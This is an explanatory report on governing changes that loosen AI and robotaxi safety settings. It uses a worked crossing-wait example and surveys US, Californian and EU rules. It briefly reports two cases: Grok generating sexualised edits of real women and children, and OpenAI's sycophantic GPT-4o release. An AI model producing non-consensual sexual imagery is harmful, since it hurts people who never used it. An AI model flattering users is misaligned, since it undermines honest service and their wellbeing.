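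Most victims of image editing by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were not its users. In late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a long-standing critic of X, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

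The Washington Post reported that xAI had been tracking "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent with the chatbot, and had loosened its limits on sexual material to attract users. CNN reported that Musk had complained inside the company about over-censorship. When a stranger used Grok to alter a woman's photograph, the measure counted the time spent by the stranger and by everyone who came to look, but none from the woman. Even a perfect survey of Grok's users would have missed her, because she was harmed without using the chatbot.

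xAI's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images without protecting anyone from a subscriber. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. By the middle of the month X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. A European investigation followed, and reporters found that some versions of Grok would still make such images weeks later.

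This harm was unusually easy to measure because the images were public and a campaign group could count them without access to xAI's systems. xAI could have sampled its own output on the first day. It could also have tested the feature before release by prompting it to undress consenting adults in photographs.

### Measures that could register the harm

OpenAI had the beginnings of a better measure before the sycophancy episode. In March 2025, its researchers and a group at MIT published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported the most loneliness and dependence and the least time spent with others. The trial randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. According to OpenAI, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release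 checks.

A firm could ask a random sample of users the same questions before and after a change, and assign the change at random. The sample should include people who have stopped using the product, since they may be the ones who recovered or the ones it harmed most. Reporting time spent separately for the heaviest 1 percent of users would show whether growth came from many people finding the chatbot useful or from a few who could not stop using it.

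Surveys will find few suicides and can't reach strangers in photographs. To learn about these harms, the firm needs reports from outside its own data, such as complaints from relatives and requests to remove images. These reports will be incomplete and late. OpenAI's testers noticed something was off in April 2025, but the company launched anyway, so the person who reads the reports also needs the authority to stop a change that users like.

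## How to approve, release and reverse a change

Before it has any results, a firm can settle many arguments about a loosening by deciding who must approve the change, what evidence they need, and which result would oblige it to restore the old setting. Chemical plants, makers of medical software and carmakers already have procedures for this, and robotaxi and chatbot firms could borrow from them.

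A hypothetical robotaxi firm has 2,000 cars, which together wait at pedestrian crossings 100,000 times a day. Each car waits 2.0 seconds after the last pedestrian has cleared its path, and the firm wants to cut this to 1.2 seconds.

### Four procedures already in use

Since 1992, 29 CFR 1910.119 (full text in eCFR, the online code of federal regulations) has required US chemical plants to manage changes formally, because a new valve or a hotter reaction can defeat protections designed for the original process. Before any change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers need training before the process restarts. Plants usually end the procedure with a safety review before start-up and audit it later, according to Control Global's *Managing Change to Follow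 OSHA-PSM Standard*. The employer must also start investigating within 48 hours any incident, including a near miss, that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release.

This procedure, called management of change, might have caught two of Uber's decisions before the Tempe crash. Uber would have had to state how long Volvo's braking system would stay off. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* explains that a 2009 memorandum from the workplace-safety regulator extends the procedure to some staffing and budget changes, so Uber might also have had to review its removal of the second employee. But the rule exempts "replacements in kind", and an engineer could claim much the same exemption by describing a shorter wait as routine tuning. The rule also lets employers authorise their own changes.

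The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve some software changes before the manufacturer makes them, under a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then release a covered change without a new application, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan for the crossings might allow any wait from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds if the cars pass a set of tests fixed in advance. The firm could not pick easier tests after seeing the results,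 but nobody would learn about a harm that the agreed tests don't measure.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles in the European Union, Japan and some other countries, but not the United States. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, for up to three years. The manufacturer then records what each update does, which vehicles will get it and whether it affects any system the authority has approved. If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. With these records, an investigator could find out which cars had the 1.2-second wait on a given day. The regulation would not block the shorter wait if the cars still met the requirements for approval.

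UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. A safety case is a structured argument that supports specific claims with evidence. If the evidence that a car won't set off into someone's path assumes it waits two seconds first, anyone who shortens the wait has to find new evidence for that claim. The standard also tells firms to attach measurable indicators to their claims, so that bad results on the road can show a claim to be false. It doesn't specify how safe the product must be. A safety case could have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault before release, but only if somebody had written down that staying stopped for a bus depended on how the software predicted other people's intentions.

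The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Procedure | What it would catch | What it could miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management of change | A change nobody reviewed, including a staffing cut | A change that someone labels routine | Days or weeks for each change |
| Predetermined change control plan | A change outside the agreed limits, or one that fails the agreed tests | A harm those tests don't measure | Months for the plan, little for later changes |
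| UN Regulation 156 | An unrecorded update, or one that affects an approved system | A looser setting that still meets the requirements | Little, unless the authority has to approve the update |
| UL 4600 safety case | A change that removes the evidence for a claim | A dependency nobody wrote down | Months to build, then days or weeks |

### Writing down the hazard and the reason

The firm starts with the specific hazard that someone who has just cleared the car turns back, or a straggler follows, as the car starts to move. If the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and sets off 0.8 seconds earlier than under the old setting, it has moved about half a metre and reached 1.2 m/s by the time it would previously have started. If someone steps back in front of it at that moment, and it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops about a metre from where it had been waiting. Automatic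 braking, the remaining safeguard, is therefore adequate if the car waited well back from the crossing, but not if its bumper was already at the line.

The firm has a commercial reason for the change, because passengers complain about the wait, and a safety reason, because impatient drivers sometimes swing around the stopped car and across the crossing. It decides to count close calls by the robotaxi and by drivers passing it in one measure. A close call is any moment when either vehicle is within one second of hitting someone at the crossing. The current rate is 40 close calls per million waits, 36 involving the robotaxi and four involving a passing driver.

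The engineers who propose the change know the system best, so it makes sense for them to write the first draft of the statement of its benefit and hazard. A safety team is more likely to add a hazard that the engineers would prefer not to find. The firm could have both contribute and keep both versions. A poor statement is often easy to recognise because it quantifies the benefit but describes the hazard only in general terms.

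### Fixing the evidence in advance

The old setting has already produced evidence, because whenever a car waited the full two seconds, its sensors recorded what people did between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds into the wait. In one year, cars waited 36.5 million times, and someone stepped back into the car's path during that interval 1,825 times, or once in 20,000 waits.

The firm replays those 1,825 scenes with the shorter wait. The simulated car touches someone in four of them, each time because it had stopped too close to the crossing. The engineers revise the proposal so that a car uses the 1.2-second wait only if it has stopped at least 1.5 metres back. They then test the revised rule on another year's recordings, because they designed it to fix failures in the first set.

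This time there are no contacts. By the rule of three, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the change would cause fewer than three contacts a year, if people behave as they did in the recordings. Three contacts a year would be a lot to accept for a slightly quicker ride. People may also react differently to a car that moves sooner, so the firm needs a trial on the road.

The replay predicts two more close calls per million waits involving the robotaxi. The engineers expect three fewer involving passing drivers, so the total should fall from 40 to 39. If that is right, the change narrowly qualifies as a recalibration.

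Before the trial, the firm decides that the change will pass only if the trial rules out a 50 percent rise in close calls. A standard of no statistically significant rise would be too weak, because almost any change would meet it in a short trial. The change could pass and still cause a smaller rise, but ruling out a 20 percent rise would take about five times as long. The firm accepts the wider margin only because the replay independently predicts almost no change in close calls.

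It then files the measure, the pass mark and the end date somewhere the project team can't edit them. If the team later wants to exclude some incidents as unrepresentative, the approver can check whether the original plan allowed it.

### Choosing who approves

Nobody responsible for growth should approve the change, including a safety manager whose bonus depends on the number of rides. An internal head of safety knows the system and can decide quickly, but must keep working with the people whose project they reject. A committee, such as the ones Waymo used for its school-bus fix and recall, brings more knowledge but makes it easier for each member to assume that someone else checked the details. An outside assessor is more independent but slower, and sees mainly what the firm chooses to show.

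For the crossing change, the head of safety decides and reports to the board, and an outside assessor checks the replay, because the change puts pedestrians at risk without their agreement. The chief executive can overrule a refusal only in writing, and the firm must publicly disclose the override. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made a partly similar promise that behaviour problems could block a launch.

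The timing of approvals can reveal a weak approver. Someone who approves a 200-page submission within two hours, or always approves the day before a launch, is probably signing without reviewing the change.

### Releasing in stages

The firm can release the shorter wait in one district or to a random selection of cars everywhere. Starting in one district makes it easy to avoid schools and to tell residents, but any difference in close calls may come from the streets rather than the shorter wait. The firm chooses random selection because it gives a fairer comparison, and keeps the old wait near schools for every car, since children may be more likely to run back.

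In the first stage, 100 cars use the new wait for two weeks. They make 70,000 waits, which would produce about three close calls at the old rate. The firm will stop if there are eight or more, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. This stage mostly protects against gross mistakes, since it would detect a tripling of close calls only about 60 percent of the time.

In the second stage, a random half of the fleet uses the new wait for six weeks. Each half waits 2.1 million times, and the half with the old setting should have about 84 close calls. The table shows what the firm will decide if the old-setting half has exactly 84.

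| Close calls with the 1.2-second wait | Decision |
|---|---|
| 93 or fewer | Extend the change to the rest of the fleet |
| 94 to 111 | Continue for six more weeks, then restore 2.0 seconds if the trial still can't rule out a 50 percent rise |
| 112 or more | Withdraw the change and restore 2.0 seconds in every car |

If the engineers' prediction is right, the change has about an 80 percent chance of passing after six weeks. If close calls have really risen by 50 percent, it has about a 2 percent chance. The firm checks for harm every week but judges success only at the end, because each extra test for success is another chance to pass by luck. Testing five times at even intervals, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, raises the chance of at least one error to about 14 percent.

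The whole procedure takes about 12 weeks, including four for preparation and approval. Each ride includes two or three of these waits, so until the change arrives a passenger loses about two seconds a ride. If the prediction is right, an immediate release would also prevent about six close calls.

After the full release, the firm could keep 5 percent of its cars on the old wait. This would help it notice if pedestrians or other drivers gradually adapted to the new behaviour. Detecting a 50 percent rise would take about seven months. If the change was a good one, those cars would be left with the worse setting.

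### Making the reversal happen

A second reversal trigger responds to a single event. If a car with the shorter wait touches a pedestrian within two seconds of setting off, the firm restores the old wait in every car that day and investigates afterwards. If such a contact happens about once a year in the whole fleet under the old setting, the trigger has about a 6 percent chance of stopping a harmless change during the six-week stage. That risk is acceptable when the firm can resume the trial after a few days.

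Automatic triggers are useful because they reverse a change before anyone can argue that a bad result was a fluke. Some bad results are flukes, though, and a person who examines the evidence may make a better decision than one based on a count alone. The firm can therefore restore the old setting automatically and let the approver decide whether to try the change again. The trigger has failed if the cars keep the new setting while managers debate what counts as "contact".

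The firm must also be able to return to the old 2.0-second wait. Other updates will arrive during the trial, and the old wait may not have been tested with them, so engineers should include it in the tests for every release until the trial ends.

### Publishing the record

The published record gives the old and new waits, the dates, the reason, the pass mark, the results and whether any trigger fired. Publishing the plan before the trial makes it hardest to hide a failure, but it may attract people who want to test the cars by stepping out in front of them, a risk that publishing everything at the end avoids.

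Chatbot firms have good reason to withhold some details, because knowing the exact threshold of a filter against weapons questions would help people get around it. They can still publish the date of a change, the kinds of question it affects, and how often the chatbot wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly answers. Readers would learn almost nothing from a description such as "improved responses to sensitive topics" or, for a vehicle, "smoother behaviour at crossings".

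### What California requires

A robotaxi firm with a permit could shorten this wait in California without prior approval. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, lists seven changes that need prior approval: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph above the permitted one, a new area, the lifting of a restriction on a condition such as bad weather, a new vehicle model and different operating hours. None concerns how long a car waits, how closely it passes people or how sure its software must be before it stops.

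Under the speed rule, a firm whose permit says 25 mph could go up to 40 mph without approval, although its cars would have about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy. But the rule measures every increase from the speed on the permit, not from the last release, so the firm can't keep adding 15 mph without approval. A regulator could use the same approach for other settings.

When a change does need approval, the firm must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. Waymo's fleet covers about that distance in an hour, so this testing may reveal an obvious fault but can't show much about crashes. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete and 30 more to ask for corrections.

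The safety case is the more demanding part. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must describe the firm's safety management system, with examples of incidents and the firm's responses. The DMV can therefore learn how the firm generally handles changes without being told about this particular one. Firms can also face penalties if they fail to report, within ten business days, changes to the information in an application. Read broadly, that rule might cover a change to a wait time specified in the safety case, but the section it refers to deals with contact details and the seven listed changes.

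After release, the regulator regularly receives data on stalled cars, one of the main drawbacks of caution, but not on the close calls that might follow a loosening in deployed cars. Firms must report stalled cars every quarter, but they report hard braking only under testing permits, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Even then, they report only braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, which leaves out many crossings.

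Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. A legal start after 1.2 seconds would not lead to a notice, and the notices carry no set penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV can ask for the software version involved in an incident, but firms don't have to report each new version.

California's new powers are more useful after something has gone wrong. Before the April 2026 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also limit a fleet's size, hours or roads, as it did on 11 November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo gets the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. This resembles a reversal trigger, except that nobody has set the triggering result in advance.

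### Federal crash reports

Under NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a firm must report to the federal government within five days if a car under automated control hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag, or is in a crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital. None of the close calls in the trial would have to be reported, so the first official sign of a bad crossing setting could be an injured pedestrian.

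In June 2025 the regulator loosened these requirements. Firms previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, and had to report every crash of a driverless car. They can now leave out minor crashes in which another vehicle strikes the robotaxi, so federal data will contain fewer of the rear-end strikes that might show a car is too hesitant. For driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, firms no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should strengthen the programme instead.

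NHTSA justified the change by saying that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that firms usually called straight away about notable crashes. It estimates that reporting now takes firms 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the fall comes from better estimates. The argument about deadlines is convincing, because an early report is of little use if nobody follows it up for several days. It is less convincing for the crashes that firms no longer report, since a pattern of minor crashes can be the earliest sign of a fault.

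Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the federal regulator, plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with tests to measure them, before the end of the president's term. A test of how cars behave at a crossing could set a minimum standard, but a firm whose cars did much better could still loosen their behaviour to that minimum without telling anyone.

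### Duties on AI developers

AI developers have more duties to disclose their safety policies than changes in how a model behaves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This requirement would cover a revision like the one Anthropic made to its scaling policy in February 2026. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. A small change to a filter's threshold probably isn't a substantial modification, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious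 injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and publish details of it. Users could therefore notice if a firm rewrote the protocol, but not if an update made the model follow it less reliably.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to regulators or business customers, so a user may never learn that a chatbot now answers questions it used to refuse. A substantial modification to an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk requires a fresh assessment. Changes the provider specified at the first assessment don't require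 a new one, which is close to the FDA's approach. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, and most ordinary chatbots would fall outside them.

### Do these procedures freeze bad settings?

The obvious objection is that a firm will keep bad cautious settings longer if every loosening takes 12 weeks. Suppose the crossing firm tightens ten settings a year after incidents, and five prove unnecessary. If it can review only one loosening at a time, it can undo about four a year, so its cars will gradually become more hesitant. A manager who knows how hard it is to loosen a setting may also be reluctant to tighten one, even with good reason.

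A firm should collect evidence before it loosens a setting, but it can usually tighten one first and collect the evidence afterwards. Problems from an unnecessary tightening, such as complaints and stalled cars, usually appear within days, while serious injuries from a bad loosening may take years to appear. Tightening still needs some review beforehand, because a tighter setting can also make a car block an ambulance or get hit from behind.

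A firm can keep unnecessary restrictions from accumulating by letting each emergency tightening expire after 90 days unless the evidence supports keeping it. The firm would then return to a setting that had already passed review, so it wouldn't need to repeat the whole procedure. Managers would also have less reason to hesitate before tightening, since an unnecessary restriction would end by itself.

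That doesn't help with cautious settings that a firm chose at launch and never tested against anything looser. For these, the firm could run several reviews at once and require less evidence where the only people at risk are users who have chosen to accept the risk. It could also get approval in advance for rare conditions. For example, a change control plan for Waymo's confirmation checks could have included a tested alternative for blackouts. Staff could have switched it on when the power failed, and it would have expired once the power returned.
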